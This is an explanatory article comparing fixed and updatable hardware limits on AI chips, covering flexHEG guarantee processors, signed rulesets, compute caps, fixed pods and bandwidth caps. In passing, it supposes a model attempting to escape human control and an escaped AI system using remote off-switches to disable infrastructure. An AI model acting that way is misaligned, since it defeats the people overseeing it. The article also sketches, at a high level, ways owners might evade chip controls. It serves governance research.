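# Updatable Rules or Fixed Limits on AI Chips

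## What fixed limits and updatable rules on AI chips are

A fixed limit on an AI chip is a restriction that the maker sets at manufacture and that nobody can change on chips already sold. An updatable rule is a restriction or check in signed code that authorised parties can replace after the sale. Both are ways to govern AI through the processors that train and run AI models. These processors are called AI chips or accelerators, and the usual example is Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres. A regulator who wants to prevent very large training runs could require makers to build into every chip either a permanent limit or a rule that the regulator, or a group of states, can later rewrite. Chips stay in use for years, during which AI development methods and agreements between governments can change.

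### Why chips are a point of control

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, need very large numbers of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a frontier developer uses. The supply chain depends on a handful of companies, chiefly Nvidia for design, TSMC of Taiwan for fabrication and ASML of the Netherlands for manufacturing equipment. TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

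Computing power is easier to control than data and algorithms, which anyone who has them can copy. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three distinguishing properties of computing power: outsiders can detect it, since large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity; governments can deny access to it; and it comes in countable units. Rules on AI chips would also affect little else. O'Gara and colleagues cite a figure that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023.

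### Compute thresholds and the size of a training run

Compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The total FLOP in a training run measures its training compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) distinguishes FLOP from FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, which measures how fast a chip or cluster works.

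A compute threshold is an amount of computation or chip performance above which a rule applies. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Both thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves. US export controls use thresholds on chip performance instead.

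Suppose regulators want a hard cap of 10^26 FLOP on any training run. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, which is the same order of magnitude as the H100's speed, would need about 3,200 years to reach that total by itself. A hundred thousand such chips at full speed would reach it in under twelve days. A counter that covers only one chip's work cannot show when the whole run has reached the cap, so the chips have to share their counts to enforce it. They don't have to share counts to enforce a cap on one chip's speed, or on the bandwidth of its links to other chips, because everything the limit concerns happens on that chip.

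### Firmware, signatures and attestation

Firmware is low-level code that controls a device's basic functions. Many devices have secure boot, so they start only firmware with a valid signature from the maker. Some add rollback protection, in which the device rejects any version whose number does not exceed a value in its secure memory, so an owner cannot reinstall an older, laxer version. Secure boot is weaker against someone who can physically tamper with the device. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes attacks in which a voltage glitch, timed to the signature check, makes unprotected hardware accept unsigned code.

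A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Governable AI* (2025) describes how to sign and check a file of rules. The signer's computer reduces the file to a hash, a short string that changes if any part of the file changes, and a chip in a USB key signs the hash with the private key. The device that receives the file computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that it matches the signed one. The check fails if anyone has altered the file along the way, so the file can travel over insecure channels.

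Attestation uses the same mathematics, but here the device signs a statement about its identity, code or activity with its own private key, and an outsider checks the signature with the device's public key. Ansari reports that the H100 already has the basic components: keys fused into the chip at manufacture, secure boot and attestation. Nvidia built them to protect customers' data in the cloud, and they are far from secure enough against a state with physical access to the chips.

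### The range of designs

The least changeable kind of limit is a capability that the maker leaves out of the silicon. If a chip is built without fast links to other chips, no code can add them. Companies already sell deliberately weakened chips, and CSIS cites estimates that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. Leaving out a capability can make a run of 10^26 FLOP slow or awkward, but it cannot enforce an exact cap at that size because nothing counts the operations.

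The next step along is a limit set in fuses or permanent memory. Mask ROM holds its contents in the circuit pattern itself. An antifuse is a tiny connection that starts open and closes permanently under high voltage, so the maker can write different values into different batches after fabrication, but only once. One limit a maker could set this way is the "fixed set", in which a chip exchanges data at high speed only with a pre-authorised group, or pod, and has slow links to everything outside. A pod of 1,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second would take more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The fixed set therefore acts as a rough cap at that level, as long as the slow links stop anyone from joining pods together. Those links are becoming less of a barrier, since startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, as Ansari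 notes. The maker could instead write the figure 10^26 into permanent memory beside a counting circuit. This would make the cap exact, but the chips would have to share counts, and neither the number nor the counting method could be changed later.

Some designs combine a fixed circuit with a permission that somebody must keep renewing. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of small security blocks spread across each chip, each controlling an essential piece of logic. A block's usage allowance is zero when the chip powers on. It rises when the block receives a valid signed licence and falls by one with each operation, and when it reaches zero the block stops the logic it controls. Petrie puts the public keys in mask ROM because antifuses are written after manufacture and could be misconfigured, by accident or on purpose. Nobody can alter what the blocks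 do, but whoever signs the licences decides whether the chip keeps working. The licensing authority would therefore enforce a cap of 10^26 FLOP by refusing to renew licences for chips in a run that was about to pass it, and would need some other source of information to know when a run was that close.

With signed firmware, the rule is written in code that only the maker can sign on today's chips. The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, which firmware could read to enforce a cap. However, the designers meant the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against a determined adversary. The maker could lower the cap to 10^25 or raise it to 10^27 by signing one update. A foreign buyer would have to trust the maker, and probably the maker's government too.

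That dependence is the reason for requiring several signatures. Under a "k of n" scheme, the chip stores the public keys of n signers and accepts a new ruleset, the set of rules it enforces at a given time, only when at least k of those signers have signed it. Petrie and Aarne write out the check as a short program that computes the hash of the update, ignores unknown signers and duplicates, verifies each remaining signature, and accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures. For a treaty, the signers might be states or blocs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls them approvers, and in its design the factory loads their keys when it assembles the device. If all approvers must sign, any one of them can keep the cap at 10^26 by refusing to sign.

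In the most changeable design, an update can also alter the list of signers or the number of signatures that later updates need. Petrie and Aarne suggest different requirements for different changes. For example, moving the cap within an agreed range might need signatures from three of five states, while admitting a sixth state might need four.

A single chip can combine a fixed limit with an updatable one. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which concerns budgets for AI agents, puts a permanent maximum in the hardware and adds a signed, renewable licence that can never exceed it. For training runs, the maximum might be 10^27 FLOP and the current licence 10^26 FLOP. Regulators could raise or lower the licensed amount, but a stolen key or bad decision could not raise it above the maximum.

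### The two parts of a flexHEG

The most developed proposal for updatable rules is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which originated with the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* called for a mechanism whose rules decision-makers could change "without retooling the hardware". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the design's two components in detail.

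The guarantee processor (called the "secure processor" in the memo) is a small general-purpose processor between the AI chip and the rest of the world. It has access to the data and instructions that go in and out, checks them against the rules or claims in its firmware, and can encrypt and sign what leaves. It can also block operations if the firmware includes a ruleset. It needs a reliable clock because updates and licences expire. Its designers want it to be open source so that rival states can inspect it for back doors. A small processor is far easier to inspect than a whole AI chip.

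The secure enclosure is the physical casing around the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. It is meant to keep the owner from reaching the wiring and bypassing the rules or stealing the signing keys. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive one immediately wipes the keys and can also destroy the chip, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses. In April 2026, Ansari rated the flexHEG architecture as still needing research and development.

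Petrie and Aarne describe a method by which the guarantee processors could enforce the 10^26 cap across a whole cluster. Each processor keeps a log, which starts with its own chip's count at zero, and adds the chip's operations to that count. When the chip sends data to another chip, the log is sent with it. The receiving processor copies the entries for any chips missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for any chip listed in both. The sum of the entries is the most computation that could have contributed to the data on that chip. If the next operation would take the sum past 10^26, the guarantee processor blocks it.

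Separate entries for each chip prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. With a single running total, A would add B's reported 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. A log with separate entries would list 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, giving the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such chips normally exchange.

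Data from outside the cluster is a harder problem, because a developer could stop at the cap, export the half-trained model, and feed it back in as supposedly new data with the count at zero. Petrie and Aarne would require either an auditor's confirmation of where the data came from or a long delay before the chips accept it. They estimate that with a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 FLOP in steps of 10^26 would take at least 30 months. Sharing counts also does little to stop a developer from training several networks separately, each under the cap, and then running them as parts of one system. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this gap, though they expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model.

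### Measuring, enforcing and changing

Chip controls vary independently in whether the chip measures its work, whether it enforces anything, and whether anybody can change either function. Discussions of chip controls often merge these three questions.

| Design | Measures the training run | Enforces a limit | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast links left out of the silicon | No | Indirectly | Nobody |
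| Pod of 1,000 chips set by antifuses | No | Indirectly | Nobody |
| Embedded off-switch | Only the chip's own operations | Yes | Nobody can change the circuit; the licence issuer controls permission |
| Cap in maker-signed firmware | Yes, if chips share counts | Yes | The maker |
| flexHEG with a ruleset | Yes | Yes | The approvers |
| Verification-only flexHEG | Yes | No | Authorised signers issue updates; the owner may decline them |

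The verification-only chip in the last row proves claims about its use but blocks nothing. With the 10^26 cap, it would let a larger run go ahead, but the developer could not then produce a valid certificate that the run had stayed below the limit. Verification requires less of the hardware than enforcement does. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verification, whereas a guarantee about future use needs an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. Updates can also be voluntary, because the attestation shows which version of the checks the chip ran. Enforcement requires some way to make owners install new rules, usually an expiry date on the old ones.

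Chip owners can also restrict their own chips without an outside rule-maker. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which an owner locks its chips to a ruleset for a fixed period, cannot undo the lock, and can prove to others that it is in place. For example, two rival developers could each accept the 10^26 cap for a year on condition that the other did the same.

Advocates of updatable rules want chips that both measure how they are used and enforce rules, which authorised parties can replace as technology and agreements change. Advocates of fixed limits want a restriction that nobody can alter after the chip leaves the factory, including governments, companies and anyone who steals the keys. Advocates of verification-only chips want hardware that proves how its owner has used it, and would leave any response to governments.

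## The case for rules that can be updated after sale

Dalrymple, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and Nora Ammann have made the fullest case for updatable rules. It first appeared in August 2024, in the flexHEG memo and in a longer interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024). A three-part report followed in April 2025, commissioned by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body where Ammann and Dalrymple worked.

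Most laws work by penalising people after they break them. According to *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, this may fail for the most dangerous AI systems, because a penalty might no longer matter after a catastrophe. Competing states will also keep racing unless each is confident that the others have no technical way to break the rules. The memo proposes building enforcement into the chips, which requires somebody to choose the rules.

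### The argument in steps

The four think that this choice can wait. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Nobody can predict which rules advanced AI will need.
2. Secure hardware takes years to develop and install.
3. Governments may agree on rules suddenly, perhaps after an accident, and want them to take effect quickly.
4. One general-purpose device could check or enforce most of the rules that governments might choose.
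5. Developers should therefore build general-purpose hardware now, and governments can decide on the rules later.

In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues call unpredictability a perennial problem in governing technology. They note that two years earlier, neither an international AI safety summit nor national AI safety institutes had seemed necessary. Researchers may learn that some training methods are much safer than others, and a rule could then exempt those methods. Developers will also look for loopholes. If companies began to evade a compute cap by combining separately trained networks, approvers could lower the cap, whereas the maker of a fixed limit would have to foresee this tactic. Petrie and colleagues therefore offer their policies only as illustrations, since the design allows "the deferral (and later revision)" of specific rules.

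Hardware takes longer to develop. Petrie and colleagues expected research and development to take several years, so they wanted it to begin before anyone needed the result. They thought the work would be worthwhile even without a treaty, because the same hardware would help companies protect their customers' data and their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

In their 2025 report, Petrie and colleagues describe how an agreement might come suddenly. In their scenario, security hardware spreads first for commercial reasons, and governments then require it in some exported chips. Later, an incident leads governments to want proof that nobody is starting very large training runs without international approval. The incident could be a serious case of misuse, the discovery that a new model has superhuman hacking abilities, or a model's attempt to escape human control. If general-purpose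 devices were already in the data centres, governments could send out code for the new rule. With fixed devices, they would have to hope that the maker had guessed the right rule years before, or wait for new chips.

Updatable rules could also start strict and be loosened later. An incident might convince governments that the danger is real but leave them unsure how far it extends. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that approvers could then block every workload above a moderate number of FLOP and add exceptions over time for types of work they judged safe. A permanent cap at the same level would block that work for as long as the chips lasted.

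### What rules one device could carry

The argument depends heavily on the claim that one device could carry very different rules. The table lists the main examples from the 2024 and 2025 reports.

| Rule | What the guarantee processor checks | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | How many operations, on all the chips involved, contributed to a model | Block the operation that would exceed the cap |
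| Data limit | How much training data went into a model | Block further training |
| Licence | Whether the owner has a current signed licence for a run of this size | Block the run |
| Required evaluation | Whether the model has taken a set test, and the result | Pause training, or keep the model on the chip |
| Encrypted weights | Which devices will receive the trained model | Encrypt the weights so that only approved flexHEG chips can run the model |
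| Location check | How quickly signals travel between the chip and a trusted landmark | Restrict a chip that cannot show it is in a permitted area |

A required evaluation might start automatically when a training run reaches a certain size. If the test found no dangerous capabilities, training would continue. Otherwise, the developer might have to run more tests or add safeguards before continuing. Both the test and the model could stay secret if the evaluator encrypted the test and the developer encrypted the model so that only the guarantee processor could read them. The processor would release only the result. Keeping the test secret would stop developers from training a model to pass that particular test.

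A developer could encrypt a model's weights so that customers abroad could run it privately but not copy it or remove its safeguards. Location checks work because no signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the landmark server. They are usually precise only to the country level.

In *flexHEG*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Dalrymple (2025) described more ambitious rules. Chips could block a powerful new model from running until its developer had shared it with every party to an agreement. Governments could also limit the number of advanced AI agents in the world by issuing, say, 50,000 digital tokens. An agent could run only on a chip that held a token, and people would trade the tokens like taxi medallions.

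These rules would need very different circuits. A counter with a maximum value can cap the work of one chip, but it cannot test a model or control who receives the weights. The memo therefore called for a processor that can run ordinary programs, to give decision-makers "maximum flexibility".

The programs also need detailed information. A power meter can show that a chip is busy, but not whether it is training a model on genetic sequences. The inputs listed in the interim report include the chip's instructions, the data going in and out, snapshots of its memory, and usage figures. Because the AI chip's design may be secret, outsiders can trust the traffic that passes through the guarantee processor more than the chip's own reports.

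Petrie and Aarne recommend that ambitious research focus on logging a "compute graph", a map of the calculations in a workload and how data moves between them. The guarantee processor would repeat a sample of the calculations to check that the map was accurate. They would like the processor to be fast enough to keep up with one of the 192 main computing units in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, which is about half a percent of the chip's capacity. For the most complicated rules, the checking program might be a large AI model, which would have to run on the AI chip while the guarantee processor spot-checked its calculations.

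This flexibility is limited because an update can replace code but cannot add wiring. If the guarantee processor has no access to the chip's memory, no update can introduce a rule that depends on the memory's contents. Petrie and colleagues claimed only that the device could support future rules that work by observing and checking how chips are used. Designers would still have to predict what kinds of information those rules will need.

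Chips also cannot detect some distinctions. A program that searches software for weaknesses may do the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. By 2025, the four doubted that fully automatic enforcement was feasible.

### Dalrymple's five criteria

Whoever can change the rules has power over chips that belong to someone else. In the 2025 talk, Dalrymple set out five criteria for a flexHEG that divide control between the owner and the rule-makers. The criteria use three standard terms from information security. Confidentiality means nobody else can read your data, integrity means nobody else can alter it, and availability means nobody can erase it or stop your computations.

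1. The owner can trust the device not to help anyone read or alter the owner's data, whatever later updates contain.
2. The device's core functions work without any outgoing connection.
3. Rule-makers can prevent certain computations, even if a foreign government is secretly helping the owner. A physical attack leaves the chip useless.
4. The device restricts computations only under policies that the rule-makers have disclosed, so they have no secret off-switch.
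5. Authorised parties can change the policy quickly, and can also change the procedure for later updates.

The owner therefore keeps control of confidentiality and integrity but gives up some control of availability. The no-connection criterion protects against covert surveillance and would also let a laboratory isolate a very dangerous AI system completely. Updates could still arrive through a data diode, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction.

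If the update procedure can change, one government or a small group could start the system and later share control with others without making new chips. Dalrymple also wanted updates to be able to permanently restrict all future updates. Rule-makers could then promise never to block certain kinds of computing, and the chips would enforce that promise. In the 2025 report, Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions most likely could not do this. The chips would need a permanent layer of code, almost perfect from the start, that could recognise every form of a forbidden rule, such as one that forces chips to report to the authorities.

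### How an update would work

Suppose flexHEG chips enforce a cap of 10^26 FLOP, and researchers discover a training method that produces the same dangerous capabilities with a tenth of the compute. The approvers agree to lower the cap to 10^25 FLOP.

Engineers write the new rule as code and publish it. Chip owners can read the code, compile it themselves, and check that the result matches the update they receive. The update has a version number and a lifetime, for example three months.

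The approvers then inspect the update and sign it with their private keys. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a basic arrangement in which all of them must sign. The owner of an isolated data centre could carry the signed file in by hand.

When the file reaches a chip, the guarantee processor checks the signatures and the version number. If both are valid, it installs the new rule. Rollback protection stops the owner from restoring the old cap.

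Each rule has an expiry date because an owner who prefers the old cap might not install the update. Suppose the old rule expires on 31 March and the approvers sign the new one on 10 February. A reluctant owner can keep training under the old cap for another seven weeks, until the chip's internal clock reaches 31 March and the old rule expires.

Petrie and Aarne describe another version, in which the chip needs a new licence at regular intervals and each licence states the lowest version of the rules that the chip may run. Approvers would stop chips that still use the old cap by issuing licences that require the new one. The guarantee processor could measure the interval with a clock or by counting its own cycles, but if it counts cycles, an owner could secretly leave chips idle and save up permitted use for later.

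A chip whose rules have expired could lock until its owner installs the update, or it could fall back to a baseline ruleset, a simple permanent set of rules that might limit only the size of a cluster. Chips would form clusters themselves after confirming with one another that their combined speed was below the limit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares this baseline to a bill of rights, because whoever approves updates could never take away the right to small-scale computing. But nobody could force owners to correct a mistake in the baseline.

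Approvers might also fail to agree on a new rule before the old one expires, which would lock every chip in the world. To prevent this, the basic arrangement lets some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rule.

### Three months or ten minutes

The 2024 and 2025 reports both suggest that chips should need an update about every three months. Routine updates at this interval would get security fixes and agreed changes onto every chip without making data-centre operators install new code constantly. The first versions might last only one month, so that engineers could correct early mistakes quickly. Approvers could lengthen the interval as the code became more reliable, or shorten it if AI began to change faster.

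In the talk, Dalrymple suggested a much shorter interval, "every 10 minutes maybe", so that governments could respond to an AI catastrophe while it was happening. In 90 days, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, could do about 7.8 × 10^26 operations, enough for nearly eight training runs at the 10^26 cap. In ten minutes, it could do 6 × 10^22, less than a thousandth of one run.

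The interval is a setting that updates can change, so the same hardware could use either. But governments could not count on switching to ten minutes once an emergency had begun, because owners control what reaches their chips and could block a signal to stop. As Petrie and colleagues note in the 2025 report, the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires. If a chip's current rules had two months left, an uncooperative owner could ignore the emergency update for that long. Approvers would therefore have to introduce the short interval in advance, at least for the chips that worried them most. Those chips would need a constant supply of newly signed rules, which Dalrymple proposed to broadcast and bring in through data diodes.

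### Support and adaptations

The idea has found some support outside the original group. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, applies it to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, agrees that updatable rules would prevent obsolete regulations from piling up, and proposes starting with only three:

- Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
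- The most capable models run only on approved installations, which prevents unauthorised copying.
- Chips check in periodically, and lose some capability if they miss the deadline.

None of these limits what a developer can train. Governments would add stronger rules through a multilateral process as trust grew. Unlike in the emergency scenario, the purpose of updates here is to let the first rules be mild enough for countries and companies to accept. Gomes thinks the main obstacle is persuading chipmakers to adopt the hardware, more than building it.

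*Resourced Authority* adapts the design for AI agents and requires the budget in any updatable rule to be in units that hardware can measure, such as FLOP, running time or the number of times an agent uses a tool. People or software outside the chip would judge whether an agent had caused harm.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) offers separate support for adjustable control, though not specifically for flexHEG. It points out that limits on a whole chip, such as those in US export controls, are no use to someone who wants to run frontier models, and that a complete shutdown would disrupt other work on the same system. It favors a chip that would run at full speed and slow down by degrees when necessary.

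Ansari favours using the counters on existing chips for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and guarantee processors where governments need stronger assurance. However, Ansari warns that a guarantee processor creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published an estimate of how much performance a chip would lose by passing all its data through one.

Members of the original group have also broadened their case. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, focuses on commercial benefits and makes enforcement optional. It compares today's AI market to the used-car market before odometers, when buyers had no good way to check sellers' claims. The essay lists updatability as a separate design requirement and calls for a three-year research programme costing about $30 million.

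### Which premises evidence could test

Most of the premises are empirical. For example, researchers could test whether rules are hard to predict by looking at how long existing ones have lasted. Executive Order 14110 lasted only fifteen months before a change of administration ended it, which shows that politics can change rules as quickly as technology can. The example also counts against updatable limits, because rule-makers who can update a limit to keep it effective can just as easily remove it. If a simple limit on cluster size worked well for ten years, the ability to update it would have been worth little.

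The August 2024 memo predicted that a concentrated effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari gave flexHEG the rating for plausible designs that have no working prototype. This gives some support to the premise that hardware is slow to develop, but also reason to doubt the four's own timetable.

To test whether one device could carry many kinds of rule, engineers can build it, write the rules, and pay experts to break them. They can also measure the overhead. The interim report estimated that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fast links would take roughly 3 percent of the chip's capacity. The links carry 900 billion bytes per second and encryption takes about 60 operations per byte, which comes to 5.4 × 10^13 operations per second out of 1.98 × 10^15. Dedicated circuits could do this work instead. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would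 normally tolerate a 1 to 2 percent increase in cost, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent if senior leaders strongly supported the system.

Whether governments will suddenly agree is a political forecast that no experiment can settle in advance. The conclusion also rests on a value judgement about whether buyers should have to accept a chip without knowing what rules it might later enforce. The four reply that if governments came to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons, they would control chips anyway, through inspections, reporting requirements and limits on who could buy them. Rules that run inside the chip would then be less intrusive than the alternatives. This argument is much weaker if governments would otherwise leave most chip owners alone.

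## The case for limits that cannot be changed

When a chip's limits are fixed, buyers can find out everything it will ever restrict before they pay for it, whereas buying an updatable chip means accepting rules that nobody has written yet.

No author defends permanent limits on AI chips outright. Proposals for fixed designs usually present them as options alongside adjustable ones. For example, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests fixed sets and bandwidth bottlenecks as well as licences that need regular renewal. O'Gara and colleagues, who describe the fixed set in detail, think that uncertainty about future risks makes flexible mechanisms more valuable. This section therefore draws its case for permanence from several sources, including the history of nuclear inspections and the writings of people who favour updatable rules.

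### What permanence would offer

A fixed limit has only one job, so its mechanism can be small. To find out what a fixed speed limit does, an inspector examines the circuit that sets the speed and any wiring that could bypass it. For an updatable rule, the inspector also has to examine the clock, the code that checks signatures and the list of signers. Even then, the next update could change the result.

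A fixed limit also has no update key for anyone to steal. O'Gara and colleagues list an unauthorised instruction to raise the limit as one of the attacks on adjustable limits. This attack cannot work on a chip that has no way to receive such an instruction. Legal pressure cannot change the limit either, because the chip would not accept an update even if a government ordered the company to sign one.

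A permanent cap on a chip's speed cannot be used to turn off a working chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that malicious people, or even an AI system that had escaped its operators' control, could use a remote off-switch to disable computing infrastructure. Nvidia objects to built-in controls partly because it fears such switches.

The last advantage is credibility. Suppose a government lets its companies sell chips to a rival country and promises never to use those chips as leverage. The rival only has to inspect the chips if they accept no updates, but if the government holds an update key, the rival has to trust the intentions of that government and every later one. Fixed limits also benefit the seller, because no future administration can give in to lobbying and lift them on chips already delivered. However, the promise covers only those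 chips, so the government could still refuse to sell replacements.

Advocates of updatable rules also want some of this credibility, which is why Dalrymple wanted updates that could permanently restrict later updates. Petrie and colleagues propose binding commitments that provide it for a limited time, with owners locking their own chips to a ruleset. To avoid a gap, the parties would promise to renew some time before the old commitment expired, so the others would have some warning if one party failed to renew. If the lock is secure, this may be as credible as a permanent limit for a promise that needs to last only a year or two.

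### A cap on bandwidth

Bandwidth is the rate at which a link carries data. Large training runs need a lot of it because they divide the work among thousands of chips. In one common arrangement, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and train it on different data. At each step, every group calculates a gradient, a set of corrections to the model's weights, and the groups average their gradients before continuing. A cap on the bandwidth between groups slows this averaging.

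*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which the chips sit in pods, with fast links inside each pod. Special networking equipment would let a pod's outside link run either at a very low speed, such as 1 megabit per second, or at a standard high speed, such as 400 gigabits per second. Inspectors could tell by physical inspection which speed was in use.

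For a model with 100 billion weights and two bytes for each correction, one full gradient is 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 × 10^12 bits. It would cross the fast link in 4 seconds and the slow link in about 18.5 days. A training run needs thousands of these exchanges, so the pods could not usefully train a model together. But a written answer of 1,000 words is only about 50,000 bits and would cross the slow link in a twentieth of a second, so the pod could still run a chatbot for outside users.

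The proposal's stated aim is to make large training runs perhaps 100 times slower than they would be on the same chips with fast links, which is more modest than these figures suggest. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* leaves the best speed for outside links to further research and warns that a cap could harm other kinds of work. For example, loading the finished 100-billion-weight model onto a pod through the slow link would also take 18 and a half days. Designers could allow faster inward traffic or let operators bring models in on disks, but inspectors would then have to watch that route too.

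Most versions of the cap are not permanent. If equipment can run at two speeds, somebody has to check that it stays at the low one. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that slow cables and physical separation between pods are quick to introduce but need continued oversight of each data centre. Limits inside the chip would be more robust, but would probably take years to develop and need the maker's cooperation. Some of these limits would be in firmware, which the maker can replace. The cap is fixed only if the chip's circuits cannot run any faster, as with some chips that makers have redesigned to fit export thresholds.

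A cap on link speed built into the circuits also has a drawback. If every link is slow, the chip works badly even in a small cluster. To keep links fast within a pod and slow outside it, the chip needs a way to distinguish its own pod from everything else.

### The fixed set

The fixed set is a way to prevent a chip from ever joining a large cluster. It comes from *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation. The paper's subtitle refers to exempting chips from US export controls. A chip with this limit might be safe to sell to more countries.

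Kulp is also one of the lead authors of the 2025 report by O'Gara and colleagues, which describes how a fixed set would work:

1. The maker assembles the pod and authorises each chip to connect at full speed only to the others.
2. A root of trust, the part of the hardware on which the rest of the security depends, protects the integrity of these connections.
3. The chips test themselves for unauthorised changes, such as modified firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if they find any.

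Encrypting everything that leaves a chip, so that only devices with the right key can read it, could keep outside chips off the fast links. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt traffic between it and the server's main processor. According to the report, Nvidia would probably have to add similar circuits for NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs.

The published design is less permanent than its name suggests, because chips in large clusters fail fairly often and somebody has to replace them. If 5 percent of chips failed each year, a pod of 1,000 would be down to about 815 after four years without replacements. O'Gara and colleagues say that any solution would have to allow for replacements, and they list a secure way to make them as an open research question. Anyone who can authorise replacements holds a key, and a thief could use that key to enlarge the pod. A permanent maximum on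 the number of members would reduce this risk, since the thief could then swap chips but not add any.

The other weakness is that if the list of members is stored in firmware, the maker can change it by signing a new version, even though the owner cannot. To prevent anyone from changing the list, the maker would have to build both the list and the circuit that checks it into permanent hardware. It would also have to either forgo replacement chips or designate spares in advance.

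The report also describes an alternative, an adjustable cap, in which each chip limits how many others it will communicate with and a regulator can authorise a different number later. The chips check the number periodically and cut connections if the number has fallen. This solves the replacement problem, but the report leaves open whether anyone can build remote adjustment without creating a weakness that moderately well-funded attackers could exploit. If nobody can, the fixed version would be safer despite its rigidity.

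A fixed set still contains secrets. An attacker who extracted one chip's key might be able to pass off an outside chip as a member of the pod. But the damage would be limited to that pod, whereas a stolen update key could affect every chip that accepts it.

### What a cluster limit cannot see

A limit on cluster size roughly caps computation, but it does not show what the chips are being used for. A pod could train a model to design toxins as fast as one to forecast the weather. The limit would also block a large, harmless climate simulation that needed fast links between thousands of chips. And it does little about models that already exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a fairly small number of chips may be enough to run a model efficiently, so somebody who stole a powerful model could probably use it on a pod.

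A circuit that never reads the owner's data protects privacy because it cannot leak that data. The owner doesn't have to trust a promise about what the circuit will report.

Owners might also find ways to join pods together. O'Gara and colleagues describe an attack in which the owner breaks the protection on a few devices and uses them as bridges to carry averaged gradients between pods. This could cost far less than breaking every chip. An owner could also send data through the server's main processor instead of the restricted links. That would slow training, and designers could add further delays to discourage it.

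### Simple devices in nuclear inspections

The best evidence for simplicity comes from arms control. Before a country dismantles a nuclear warhead under a treaty, inspectors may want to confirm that it is real. They can do so by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets about its design. Since the early 1990s, researchers have worked on information barriers, devices that take the measurement and display only whether the object passed.

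The country that owns the warhead, called the host, needs to know that the device leaks no secrets, and the inspectors need to know that nobody has rigged it. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Alexander Glaser of Princeton University explained that a host that also built the device and controlled the inspection site could design "a machine that always gives you a green light".

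*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviewed almost thirty years of radiation-measurement devices for verifying warhead dismantlement and found none that both sides would accept. Most projects had treated simplicity as a way to build confidence, but few produced a simple device. One American system used five computers, and its successor ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser's own earlier device ran Linux on a modern processor.

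Their new prototype used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while modern processors have billions. They connected the computer to a standard radiation detector through two circuit boards of their own, one to power the detector and the other to turn its signals into numbers. The software took up about 4,000 bytes.

The device counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them by energy into 12 broad bins. It then compares the counts with a template, a measurement of an object that both sides accept as genuine. The comparison uses a standard statistical formula:

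χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

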